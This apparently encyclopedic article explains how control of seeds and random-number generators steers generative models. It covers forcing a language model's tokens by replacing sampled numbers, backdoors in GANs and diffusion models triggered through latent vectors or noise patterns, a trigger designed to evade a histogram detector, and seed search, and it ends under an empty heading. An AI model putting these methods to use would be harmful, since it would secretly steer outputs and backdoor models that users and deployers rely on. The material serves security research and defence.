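# Attacks on the random numbers of generative models: how control of seeds and generators can steer outputs

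## How generative models use random numbers

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other media. A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, and an image model turns noise into a picture. In both cases, random numbers determine which of many possible outputs appears. These numbers nearly always come from a deterministic program. Anyone who learns them can predict or reproduce an output, and anyone who chooses or replaces them can steer it without changing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network). Researchers planted triggers in the random inputs of image generators as early as 2021, and by 2026 they had published attacks of this kind on language models, diffusion models and watermarks.

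How much an attacker gains depends on where the random numbers enter the computation and how much of that computation the attacker can access.

### Generators, seeds and internal states

A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) is a deterministic program that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value, the seed. The seed sets the program's internal state, which it keeps in memory. At each step, the program computes an output from the state and then updates the state by a fixed rule. It takes no input after the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of states and outputs.

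Suppose a toy generator's state is a whole number from 0 to 15. At each step, the generator multiplies the state by 5, adds 3, and outputs the remainder after dividing by 16, which becomes the new state. From the seed 7, the outputs are 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, and then the cycle repeats. The seed 7 produces this same list on any computer.

This generator produces every value from 0 to 15 exactly once per cycle, so a test that only counts values finds no bias. It is still worthless for security, because a person who knows the rule and sees a single output can compute all the others. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes the usual statistical tests. Pearson's chi-square test compares how often each value occurs with how often it should, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution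 and the intended one. Neither test measures how hard it is to compute the next number, so passing them is no evidence that a generator is unpredictable.

Most of the attacks involve one of two generators, Mersenne Twister or Philox. Mersenne Twister, usually in the version MT19937, has a state of 624 words of 32 bits each, and every output is a reversible scrambling of one of those words. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that 624 consecutive outputs are therefore enough to reconstruct the whole state and compute every later number. Philox computes its n-th output directly by scrambling the number n with a key, so its state is little more than a key and a counter. This suits graphics processors (GPUs), where thousands of threads need random numbers at the same time. The designers of both generators wanted speed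 and good statistical properties rather than secrecy.

If the seed is short, an attacker can use a computer to try every possible seed instead of working out the generator's state. A 32-bit seed has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so the generator can produce at most that many different sequences, however large its state is.

A cryptographically secure PRNG (CSPRNG) is a PRNG whose outputs nobody can feasibly predict without its secret seed or state. Formally, no efficient algorithm can tell its output from true randomness. According to Prabhu and colleagues, operating systems meet this requirement by collecting physical noise, such as thermal noise and keyboard timings, in a pool and using bits from the pool to seed a cipher or hash function. Programs can get the resulting numbers from /dev/urandom on Unix-like systems and from the function BCryptGenRandom on Windows. The seed's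 secrecy matters as much as the algorithm, because a CSPRNG seeded with 42 gives the same numbers as every other copy seeded with 42. Machine-learning software mostly does not use CSPRNGs, and Prabhu and colleagues consider the overhead of cryptographic constructions untenable for most machine-learning work.

What comes out of a PRNG is an integer, usually of 32 or 64 bits, and models need other kinds of numbers. Dividing a 64-bit integer by 2⁶⁴ gives a number spread uniformly between 0 and 1. For normally distributed numbers, software can use the Box–Muller transform, which turns two uniform numbers $u_0$ and $u_1$ into

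$$z_0=\sqrt{-2\ln u_0}\,\cos(2\pi u_1),\qquad z_1=\sqrt{-2\ln u_0}\,\sin(2\pi u_1).$$

For instance, $u_0 = 0.5$ and $u_1 = 0.1$ give about 0.95 and 0.69. The formula $-\ln u$ turns a single uniform number $u$ into an exponentially distributed one. These steps add no randomness, so anyone who knows the integers can compute all the numbers derived from them.

A conversion can lose randomness, though. In *Bug in torch.multinomial*, on the forum of the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, Frank confirmed a fault that another user had traced. PyTorch's generator on ordinary processors held 632 words of state, but the routine for exponential numbers used a single 32-bit word from it to seed another generator. Each call could therefore yield only 2³² different results. With that many equally likely results, about 77,000 calls give an even chance of a repeat. Quick statistical tests would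 have missed the fault, which came to light when a user found identical random orderings among tens of thousands of samples.

### From probabilities to a token

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The computation up to this point involves no randomness.

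Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the model considers four tokens: "mat" with probability 0.5, "sofa" with 0.3, "floor" with 0.15 and "roof" with 0.05. Inverse-transform sampling lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. "Mat" gets the interval from 0 to 0.5, "sofa" from 0.5 to 0.8, "floor" from 0.8 to 0.95, and "roof" from 0.95 to 1. The sampler then draws a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it. If $u = 0.62$, the token is "sofa". Over many draws, each token appears in proportion to its probability. Reordering the tokens doesn't change these proportions, but it can change which token a particular $u$ selects.

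Before the draw, most software reshapes the probabilities with up to three settings.

Temperature divides all logits by a number $T$, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they again sum to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens and one above 1 evens the field. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. After either filter the survivors share the whole range from 0 to 1 among them. The same $u = 0.62$ can then pick a different word:

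| Setting | mat | sofa | floor | roof | Token at u = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | sofa |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | mat |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | sofa |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | mat |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | sofa |

The order in which software applies these settings affects the result. The sampler of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, applies the temperature first, then top-k and top-p, and then draws a token. In the example, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps three tokens at temperature 1 but only two at temperature 0.5, because "mat" and "sofa" together then have 93% of the probability. If the temperature is practically zero (below 0.00001), the sampler returns the most likely token. Programmers call this greedy decoding, and random numbers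 don't affect it.

The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, follows the textbook method closely. In its source file *llama sampler* (May 2026 version), a 32-bit seed starts an MT19937 generator. For each token, the code draws one uniform number and multiplies it by the sum of the unnormalised probabilities to get a target. It then adds up the tokens' unnormalised probabilities one by one and selects the token at which the total reaches the target. If the filters have left only one token, the code returns it without drawing a number, so the next token gets the random number that this one would have used.

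*The Token Not Taken* (2026) includes a demonstration that uses no language model, only four tokens with fixed probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Two generators with the same seed pick the same tokens, provided both samplers use the same number of draws in the same order. With a real model, the probabilities must also match. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying language model outputs, small numerical differences in the logits can change the sampled token even when the seed is identical.

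### The exponential trick

Adding up probabilities one after another is awkward on a GPU, which is fast when it can treat all tokens at once. The exponential trick avoids the running total. For each token $j$ the sampler draws a separate number $q_j$ from the exponential distribution with mean 1, written Exp(1), and picks the token with the largest ratio

$$\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Suppose the four draws are 1.9 for "mat", 0.8 for "sofa", 0.2 for "floor" and 1.1 for "roof". The ratios are then 0.26, 0.38, 0.75 and 0.05, so the sampler picks "floor", which has the largest ratio.

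It is not obvious that this gives each token its proper probability, but the proof is short. The largest $p_j/q_j$ belongs to the same token as the smallest $q_j/p_j$, and $q_j/p_j$ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of $p_j$. Token $j$ wins at time $t$ if its own event happens then and no other event has happened before. Integrating over all times gives

$$\int_0^\infty p_j e^{-p_j t}\prod_{i\neq j}e^{-p_i t}\,dt \;=\; p_j\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,dt \;=\; p_j,$$

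because the probabilities sum to 1.

Many papers call this procedure the Gumbel-max trick. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into $\ln p_j - \ln q_j$, and $-\ln q_j$ follows the Gumbel distribution, so the sampler can divide each logit by the temperature, add Gumbel noise and pick the token with the largest sum. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is mathematically equivalent to inverse-transform sampling and skips the cumulative sums and the normalisation. The two methods give each token the same probability, but they will generally pick different tokens from the same seed.

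vLLM uses the exponential trick, with some exceptions. In the current source code of vLLM, requests that carry their own seed always take this route on NVIDIA GPUs. Requests without a seed that use top-k or top-p can go to a faster routine from another library, FlashInfer, which draws candidates and rejects unsuitable ones. Its results are statistically equivalent but need not match token for token. In version 0.10.2, according to *Break Step* (2026), a study of models that train on text sampled with replayed noise, each seeded request gets a generator of its own, which starts from that request's seed.

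Published descriptions disagree about how Hugging Face Transformers, the most common library for running open models in Python, draws its tokens. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) lists Transformers and llama.cpp as using inverse-transform sampling, and vLLM as using the exponential trick with Philox. This is right about llama.cpp and vLLM but almost certainly wrong about Transformers. According to a reply to chrisdoyle's question on Hugging Face's forum, *Sampling*, the library relies on the sampling operations of PyTorch and similar libraries. The PyTorch operation is torch.multinomial, which takes a shortcut for single draws on both CPUs and GPUs, as recorded in the PyTorch commit note *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial*. That shortcut is the exponential trick.

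In the forum thread *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator*, Abhishek described resetting the generator to the same seed before sampling from each of four different distributions over 27 items. The sample was item 13 every time, although item 1 was three to five times as likely in each distribution. The contributor K. Frank replied with a script that divided the probabilities by exponential random numbers drawn from the same seed and took the largest ratio. Over five seeds and four distributions, the script matched all twenty of PyTorch's picks. Abhishek's seed had given item 13 a very small exponential number, which outweighed its lower probability, so the repeated result was not a bug.

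The size of this effect follows from the waiting-time argument. If token $j$ has drawn the value $q$, it wins with probability

$$e^{-(1-p_j)\,q/p_j}.$$

If a token has probability 0.05 and its draw is at the 5th percentile ($q \approx 0.051$), it is chosen 38% of the time. *Break Step* puts the same case at nearly eight times the base rate. A reused seed therefore favours particular tokens at particular positions, whatever the prompt, as long as the model gives them some chance.

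The two methods call for different attacks. An attack that substitutes one uniform number per generated token works on llama.cpp as it stands. Against vLLM or Transformers, the attacker has to tamper with a row of exponential numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, or replace the sampling routine.

### From noise to an image

Image generators use many random numbers at once. A diffusion model starts from a random tensor (an array of numbers), called the initial noise, and removes noise from it in steps until an image remains. Models in the Stable Diffusion family do this in a compressed space, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the initial noise has 4 × 64 × 64 entries, or 16,384 normally distributed numbers.

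DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit models, is a common recipe for the steps. Write $x_t$ for the noisy image at step $t$, counting down from $T$ to 0, and $c$ for the text prompt. The trained network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ estimates the noise in $x_t$. The schedule $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image should be present at each step, near 0 for almost pure noise and near 1 for an almost clean picture. You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, give the step as

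$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)+\sigma_t\,\epsilon_t,$$

where

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},\qquad \sigma_t=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}.$$

The term $\hat{x}_0$ is the current guess at the clean image. The step moves towards that guess, puts back a smaller amount of the estimated noise, and adds fresh random noise $\epsilon_t$ with strength $\sigma_t$. The user controls that strength with the setting $\eta$ (eta), which ranges from 0 to 1.

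A single entry of the tensor shows the effect of $\eta$. If the entry is 1.0, the network's noise estimate is 0.6, and the schedule goes from $\alpha_t = 0.5$ to $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.8$, then the estimated clean value is about 0.81. With $\eta = 0$, the next value is 0.997 on every run. With $\eta = 1$, it is $0.862 + 0.387\,\epsilon_t$, so a new random number shifts it at every step.

When $\eta = 0$, then, all the chance in the process sits in the initial noise $z_T$, and the finished image is a function of that noise and the prompt:

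$$x_0=f_\theta(z_T,c).$$

This holds when the weights, schedule, and number of steps are fixed and the arithmetic rounds the same way each time. A larger eta adds more noise during sampling, but this noise normally comes from a PRNG too. If the seed fixes $z_T$ and every later $\epsilon_t$, it still fully determines the image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) needs random numbers only once. Its developers train a generator network $G$ against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and afterwards they use $G$ alone. It takes a latent vector $z$, typically a few hundred normally distributed numbers, and returns an image in a single pass:

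$$x=G(z).$$

A plain GAN has no prompt and adds no noise after $z$, so someone who chooses $z$ fully determines the image, within the range of images $G$ can make.

### Four levels of access

Text samplers, diffusion models and GANs all compute a fixed function of the weights, the user's input, the settings and a list of random numbers. Attacks differ in what the attacker must do with that list.

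An attacker with *observer access* sees only finished outputs and changes nothing. The receiver in the covert channel of Mächtle and colleagues has this kind of access. It takes a published text, recomputes the probabilities with a copy of the same model, and works out which 32-bit seed produced the text. In principle, a recovered seed lets an observer reproduce the output, and a recovered generator state also gives later outputs from the same stream if the observer knows the prompts.

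With *seed access*, the attacker can choose the seed but not alter any code. The sender in the same covert channel has this access, hiding a message in the seed and letting the software run normally. So does anyone who tries different seeds until one gives the output they want. The number of possible seeds limits what they can produce. If the model produces some text with probability $P$, finding it takes about $1/P$ seeds on average, and a 32-bit seed allows only 4.3 billion attempts per prompt. A ten-token phrase in which every token has probability 0.15 should turn up for about 25 of those seeds. If every token has probability 0.05, the expected number is 0.0004, so most likely no seed gives the phrase.

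*Generator access* removes that limit. The attacker can replace the random numbers, even with ones that no seed would produce, but does not see the model's probabilities. DiffusionHijack (You et al.) swaps the function that draws normally distributed numbers for one that returns a precomputed noise tensor. It delivers the swap through a supply-chain attack, using a software package, container image or script that the victim installs. With a GAN, generator access gives the attacker full control over which of the model's images appears. A diffusion model's output also depends on the victim's prompt, so the attacker can fix the image exactly only if they know the prompt beforehand.

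For text, how well an attacker who controls the generator can steer the output depends on the sampler. Under inverse-transform sampling, an attacker who cannot see the intervals has no reliable way to select a particular word, although if a filter has sorted the tokens by probability, a $u$ near 0 gives the most likely token and a $u$ near 1 the least likely one that survived the filter. Under the exponential trick, the attacker hardly needs to know the probabilities. In the example with the cat, the sampler chooses "roof" over "mat" as soon as the exponential number for "roof" is less than a tenth of the one for "mat". Assigning a number as small as 10⁻²⁰ to almost any token that has survived the filters would make the sampler choose it.

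With *sampler access*, the attacker can replace the random numbers after seeing the model's probabilities. The SeedHijack attack, by You and colleagues, assumes this access. Malicious code inside the running program reads the probabilities, finds the target token's interval, and returns a $u$ from inside it. To get "roof", it can return any value between 0.95 and 1. Repeating this at each step can force a whole passage of the attacker's choosing without changing the model's probabilities. The attack cannot force a token that top-k or top-p has removed, because that token has no interval, and it has no effect under greedy decoding, where the sampler ignores the random number.

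## Triggers planted in the noise of GANs and diffusion models, 2021 to 2024

A GAN's latent vector determines its output. An attacker who wants a particular kind of face can therefore generate a few thousand faces with an unmodified model, save the latent vector of the one they like, and later substitute it for another user's random draw.

An attacker who controls only the noise cannot make a GAN produce an image outside its range without also changing its weights. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) measures this limit by comparing the outputs of a GAN trained on handwritten digits with a cartoon of a devil's face. Of a million random outputs, the closest was at a squared distance of 1,820 from the cartoon. Repeatedly adjusting the latent vector to bring the image closer reduced the distance only to 821, whereas a good copy would score below 1.

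### A latent vector as the key

Most people who use large GANs download a trained copy because training one takes so long. StyleGAN, a well-known generator of human faces, needed more than 41 days of training on one high-end GPU. Attackers can exploit this reliance on downloads by publishing a copy with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

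Rawat and colleagues describe the attack with four probability distributions. The victim draws latent vectors from the sampling distribution $P_{\text{sample}}$, usually a standard normal distribution, and expects images that follow the data distribution $P_{\text{data}}$. The attacker picks a trigger distribution $P_{\text{trigger}}$ over latent vectors and a target distribution $P_{\text{target}}$ over images. The compromised generator $G^*$ must then meet two goals. On vectors from $P_{\text{trigger}}$ it should produce the attacker's targets (fidelity), and on vectors from $P_{\text{sample}}$ it should behave like a normal GAN (stealth). In the simplest case, the trigger is a single vector $z^*$ and the target a single image $x^*$, and the attacker trains $G^*$ to minimise

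$$L=L_{\text{stealth}}+\lambda\,\lVert G^*(z^*)-x^*\rVert^2 .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity counts against stealth. Any value between 1 and 100 worked.

Cruder methods have drawbacks. If the attacker just mixes copies of the target into the training data, the target also appears among the ordinary outputs, and the researchers had to make it at least 10% of the data before the model reproduced it well. The attacker can instead add a branch to the program that checks whether the input is the trigger and, if so, passes it to a second network. This bypass meets both goals perfectly, but anyone who inspects the model's structure will see the branch.

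The paper's own three methods all use the loss above. TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) trains a GAN from scratch and uses the normal GAN loss as the stealth term, so the attacker needs the training data. ReD (retraining with distillation) starts from a trained generator $G$ and needs no training data. Its stealth term penalises any difference between $G^*(z)$ and $G(z)$ on ordinary vectors. ReX (retraining with expansion) uses the same penalty but freezes the original weights and trains only new units added beside them.

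The researchers tried these methods on the GAN for handwritten digits, whose latent vectors have 100 numbers, with the devil's face as the target. They also tested BAAAN for comparison, an earlier attack that trains the generator against two opposing networks, one for normal images and one for targets. The trigger was an ordinary random vector. Results are averages over five such vectors, except in the last column, which gives the worst case for the defender. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

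| Generator | Distance from target at the trigger | FID on ordinary vectors | Closest of 1 million random images | Closest image found by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 7.68 | 1,820 | 821 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 9.71 | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.88 | 882 | 0.10 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 6.98 | 1,814 | 816 |

All four attacks reproduced the devil almost exactly, and only BAAAN noticeably worsened the digits. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and with a variational autoencoder, another kind of network that turns a latent vector into an image.

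The trigger can be an unusual vector. ReD and ReX also worked when every entry was 0 or when every entry was 100, a value that normal sampling would practically never produce. TrAIL failed with the all-zero trigger, and its FID on the digits rose to 278. The trigger can also be a family of vectors. In one experiment, any vector whose first 50 entries were zero acted as a trigger, and the other 50 entries determined which of many pictures of clothing appeared.

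In a larger test, Rawat and colleagues used ReX to plant a stop sign in StyleGAN. This took less than a day on one GPU and added 4.7 million parameters to the original 26.2 million. Pixel values changed by just over 2% on average across 10,000 ordinary faces. They also made WaveGAN, a sound generator trained on Bach piano music, output a drum sound in response to ten chosen vectors. ReD and ReX reproduced the drum about equally well, but ReD distorted the ordinary piano output about 2,000 times as much as ReX did.

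### Why the attacker needs the seed

A victim who draws latent vectors at random has almost no chance of hitting the trigger, because a single point has probability zero under a continuous distribution such as the normal. Rawat and colleagues show that if the targets lie outside the range of normal images and ordinary sampling must never produce one, a perfect attack requires the whole set of triggers to have probability zero under $P_{\text{sample}}$.

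A neural network is a continuous function, so in practice vectors very close to the trigger also produce images that resemble the target. The region affected by this leakage can still be tiny. The paper gives the example of a leak that covers every vector with only positive entries. In 128 dimensions, a random vector falls in that region with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$.

The attacker therefore has to get the trigger into the victim's program. An insider might feed it in directly. Otherwise, the attacker can derive the trigger from a seed by starting the PRNG with that seed and recording the n-th latent vector it produces, then train the model to output the target for that vector. A victim who later uses the same seed will get the target as the n-th image, even if nobody has tampered with the victim's PRNG.

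This requires the attacker to know or guess the seed. They can improve their odds by publishing the model with example code that sets the random number generator to a chosen state. Rawat and colleagues point out that StyleGAN's own sample code does something similar, so a fixed seed in a demonstration script would raise little suspicion. The victim's program must also draw its numbers in the same way and order as the attacker's. If the victim picks a 32-bit seed at random, the chance that it matches the attacker's is one in 4.3 billion per run.

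The researchers argue that the backdoor does damage even if nobody triggers it, because a compliance officer who learned that the model could produce illegal images would have it shut down. The company might also have to check everything it had made with the model. This argument about liability is plausible, but the experiments do not test it.

### What the GAN inspections missed

Rawat and colleagues assumed a defender who has the complete model but does not know the trigger. Inspecting the model's structure revealed the bypass. It also revealed ReX in the small models, because their enlarged weight matrices contain blocks of zeros where the old and new units do not connect. It did not reveal TrAIL or ReD, which leave the architecture unchanged. In StyleGAN, the weights that ReX added looked normal, and the researchers doubted that an 18% increase in size would make a defender suspicious.

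Generating a million images and looking for odd ones failed to detect most of the attacks. TrAIL brought the closest digit image to a distance of 882 from the target image of a devil, and BAAAN brought the closest CIFAR-10 image to 337 from its target, but neither image resembles its target.

Searching for a latent vector that reproduces the target worked much better. It found the devil image in the generators that TrAIL, ReD and BAAAN had corrupted. Against ReX it failed on both GANs. On the digits, it ended at a distance of 816, although a vector with a distance of 0.4 existed. The researchers suspect that the added units give the search too weak a signal to follow. A search aimed at the added weights was more successful, but a defender would have to know which weights those were. The test also favored the defender because the search used the actual target image, which someone inspecting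 an unknown model would have to guess.

In a preliminary test on the digit models, the researchers also pruned half of the activations in an early layer, starting with those that ordinary inputs activated least. This spoiled the target for TrAIL, ReD and ReX with little change to the ordinary digits, but it did not remove BAAAN's devil. They also suggested retraining a suspect model to imitate its own ordinary outputs, in the hope that it would lose any others, and recommended securing the generation of random numbers.

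### A pattern in the initial noise

A diffusion model starts from a much larger random input than a GAN, and attackers usually use a visible pattern as the trigger instead of one exact vector. The first two such attacks, BadDiffusion (Chou, Chen and Ho, *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, 2022) and TrojDiff (Chen, Song and Li, *TrojDiff*, 2023), appeared within a few months of each other. Both targeted models that don't use text prompts, in particular DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), which adds fresh noise at each step.

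An untouched model expects initial noise from the standard normal distribution $\mathcal N(0,I)$, in which every entry has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. BadDiffusion adds a trigger pattern $g$ to it:

$$x_T=g+\epsilon,\qquad x_T\sim\mathcal N(g,I).$$

TrojDiff blends the trigger image $\delta$ with the noise in a fixed proportion:

$$x_T=(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\epsilon,\qquad x_T\sim\mathcal N\big((1-\gamma)\,\delta,\;\gamma^2 I\big).$$

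Where the trigger is 1, BadDiffusion's noise has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while TrojDiff's has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.6 at its usual setting of $\gamma=0.6$.

To make the model respond to this shift, the attacker changes its training. Normally, the training program adds noise to real images and the network learns to estimate that noise. For a chosen share of the examples, the poison rate, BadDiffusion substitutes the target image $y$ and mixes in $r$, a training image with the trigger stamped on it:

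$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;y+\big(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\big)\,r+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

When $\alpha_t$ is near 1, the training example is almost the target, and when it is near 0, the example is the stamped image covered in noise. The network learns to output the noise plus a scaled copy of $r$ on these examples. At generation time, the ordinary DDPM sampler subtracts the network's output, which gradually removes the trigger and produces the target. The attacker changes the weights and the starting noise but not the sampling program.

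TrojDiff's sampler contains extra terms for the trigger, and An, Chou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Elijah* that the attacker has to switch to this separate sampler by hand. Replacing the random numbers in a victim's standard program would therefore not carry out the attack as designed.

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public Google model for CIFAR-10 images, using a grey box or a stop sign as the trigger and five targets, including a shoe and a hat. They consider a poison rate of 5% sufficient in most settings, but their results support 10% more strongly. At 5%, the outputs' structural similarity to the target, where 1 means identical, was between 0.27 and 0.65. At 10%, it was above 0.91 in all ten combinations of trigger and target, and the FID on ordinary noise was better than the original model's. On 256-by-256 portraits, adding a pair of glasses to the noise produced a picture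 of a cat when the poison rate was 20% or more.

BadDiffusion's success depends heavily on the sampler. In one test at a 10% poison rate, the mean squared error between output and target was 0.009 with the DDPM sampler and 0.128 with DDIM. An untouched model scored 0.148, so the backdoor barely worked with DDIM. VillanDiffusion, a later framework by the same researchers, extends the attack to faster samplers and to models that work in a compressed space.

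Chen and colleagues targeted whole classes of images as well as single images. When a Hello Kitty picture was blended into the noise, their CIFAR-10 model produced images that a classifier labelled as horses 90.1% of the time, about the same rate as for real photographs of horses. Other models produced handwritten eights, which do not occur in the original training data, at least 97% of the time. Others produced a nearly exact copy of one Mickey Mouse picture. With DDPM on CIFAR-10, images generated from ordinary noise had an FID of at most 4.81, compared with 4.60 for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

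TrojDiff also worked with a white square in the corner of the noise, as long as the square itself kept some noise. With a purely white square, the share of convincing eights on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 40%, and a grey patch often remained in the corner. Leaving 10% noise in the square prevented this.

Unlike the GAN attack, these attacks cannot rely on a seed. Suppose the trigger raises every number in a 14-by-14 patch by 0.5 in all three colour channels. In ordinary noise, the average of those 588 numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so an average of 0.5 is twelve standard deviations above the mean. None of the 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds is likely to produce it. Besides the altered weights, the attacker needs access to the random number generator or another way to supply the input, such as inpainting, in which a model repairs a damaged picture. Chou and colleagues found that a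 trigger in the damaged picture also made the model produce the target, so a person who can upload pictures may not need to control the random numbers.

### Detecting and removing diffusion backdoors

Chou and colleagues accidentally found a simple countermeasure: at each step, the sampler clips its estimate of the clean image to the valid range of pixel values, from −1 to 1. For a model with a 20% poison rate and a hat as the target, clipping raised the error against the target from 0.00001 to 0.11 and hardly affected ordinary images. They warned that a more advanced attack might defeat it.

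The large shift in the noise is also easy to measure. The detector in *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) makes a histogram of the numbers in the initial noise and computes how far it departs from that of normal noise. It raises an alarm if the difference is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean noise. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.067. Clean noise scored 0.031 on average, noise with the TrojDiff trigger 0.183, and noise with a BadDiffusion trigger 0.269. The detector caught every triggered input and let 99.8% of clean ones through.

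In the same paper, Sui and colleagues defeat this check with a trigger trained so that its values, once mixed with noise, have nearly the same histogram as normal noise. The trigger scored 0.025 and passed the check 99.9% of the time. A backdoored model still produced the target in 99.9% of cases when it was a single image, and in about 80% when it was any image of a given class. A histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so a fixed pattern in the arrangement can go undetected. Comparing several triggered inputs position by position would probably still reveal the pattern, since they all contain it.

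*UFID* (2024) checks the outputs instead. It adds different random noise to several copies of a suspicious input and generates an image from each. The images vary if the input is clean, but a triggered input keeps producing the target image.

Other defences examine the model before anyone uses it. Elijah, by An and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the weights. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger to the noise shifts the network's output in proportion to the trigger. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

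$$\Big\lVert\,\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\big[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big]-\lambda\tau\,\Big\rVert ,$$

where $M$ is the network, $T$ the first denoising step and $\lambda$ here a fixed scale, set to 0.5 for DDPM. It then generates a batch of images with $\tau$ in the noise. If they are all alike and not just noise, the model probably has a backdoor.

To remove the backdoor, Elijah trains the network to respond to noise containing $\tau$ the way a frozen copy of it responds to plain noise. About 20 updates disabled the original trigger, but the search could then find a new one that still produced the target. An and colleagues solved this by adding normal training on clean images, and images generated by the suspect model worked as well as real ones. After fine-tuning on clean images alone, the attack still succeeded almost every time.

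The Elijah defence was tested on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, including ones made with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. It detected backdoors with 98% to 100% accuracy, and its removal step cut the attacks' success rate by 96% to 100%. An attacker who knew about the defence and trained against the removal step failed to plant a working backdoor.

*UIBDiffusion* (2024) adapts small image perturbations, originally designed to fool classifiers, into triggers that evade both Elijah and *TERD* (2024), a later defence that also reconstructs triggers. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies it as a weakness that Elijah's search uses only the first denoising step, and instead follows the trigger's traces over many steps. In *TooBad* (2026), the attacker first looks for a trigger that already pushes a clean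 model towards the target, so planting the backdoor takes fewer poisoned examples and smaller changes to the weights.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (February 2026) proposes a check that runs during generation. The check measures how much the network's noise estimate changes from one denoising step to the next and compares the result with a baseline from clean samples. Searching the weights for a planted trigger, as Elijah does, can help only if the attacker has altered them. It would not detect an attack such as DiffusionHijack, which replaces the noise and leaves the weights unchanged.

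## What an attacker can do by choosing the seed

An attacker who can choose the seed runs the unmodified software with one seed after another and keeps the results that suit them. Inspecting the software doesn't reveal the attack because the attacker hasn't changed it. The model did generate the chosen text or picture, though it may be a very unusual output.

### The arithmetic of trying seeds

Suppose that each seed has a probability $p$ of giving a result the attacker wants. One seed misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ different seeds all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$ if their results are independent. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

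$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one in a hundred pictures of a street contains a red bicycle, then $p = 0.01$, and an attacker who tries 300 seeds has a chance of $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of getting at least one. For any small $p$, about $3/p$ attempts give the same chance, so a feature that appears once in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 seeds.

Exact wording is much harder to get. Suppose the attacker wants one particular sentence of 20 tokens, and each token carries 2 bits of information on average, which corresponds to a probability of 1/4. The whole sentence then has probability $(1/4)^{20}=2^{-40}$. Among all $2^{32}$ possible 32-bit seeds, the expected number that produce the sentence is $2^{-8}$, so the chance that any of them does is about 1 in 256. The result depends steeply on the length:

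| Length of sentence | Probability per seed | Expected hits among all 32-bit seeds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 2⁻²⁴ | 256 | almost 100% |
| 16 tokens | 2⁻³² | 1 | 63% |
| 20 tokens | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1/256 | 0.4% |
| 24 tokens | 2⁻⁴⁸ | 1/65,536 | 0.0015% |

A 64-bit seed removes this limit, since about 17 million of its values should produce the 20-token sentence. Finding one would still take about a trillion attempts, or 35 years at a thousand complete generations per second. An attacker with a copy of the model can search faster by computing the token probabilities at each step of the sentence once, then checking only each seed's random numbers against them. With 32-bit seeds, a faster search may still find no suitable seed because none exists, and the attacker would then have to reword the prompt and start again.

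Many attackers, however, don't need an exact sentence. If the goal is to have the model recommend a certain product, many different answers would do, and their probabilities add up, so trying a few hundred seeds may be enough to get one of them.

### What the seed changes in an image

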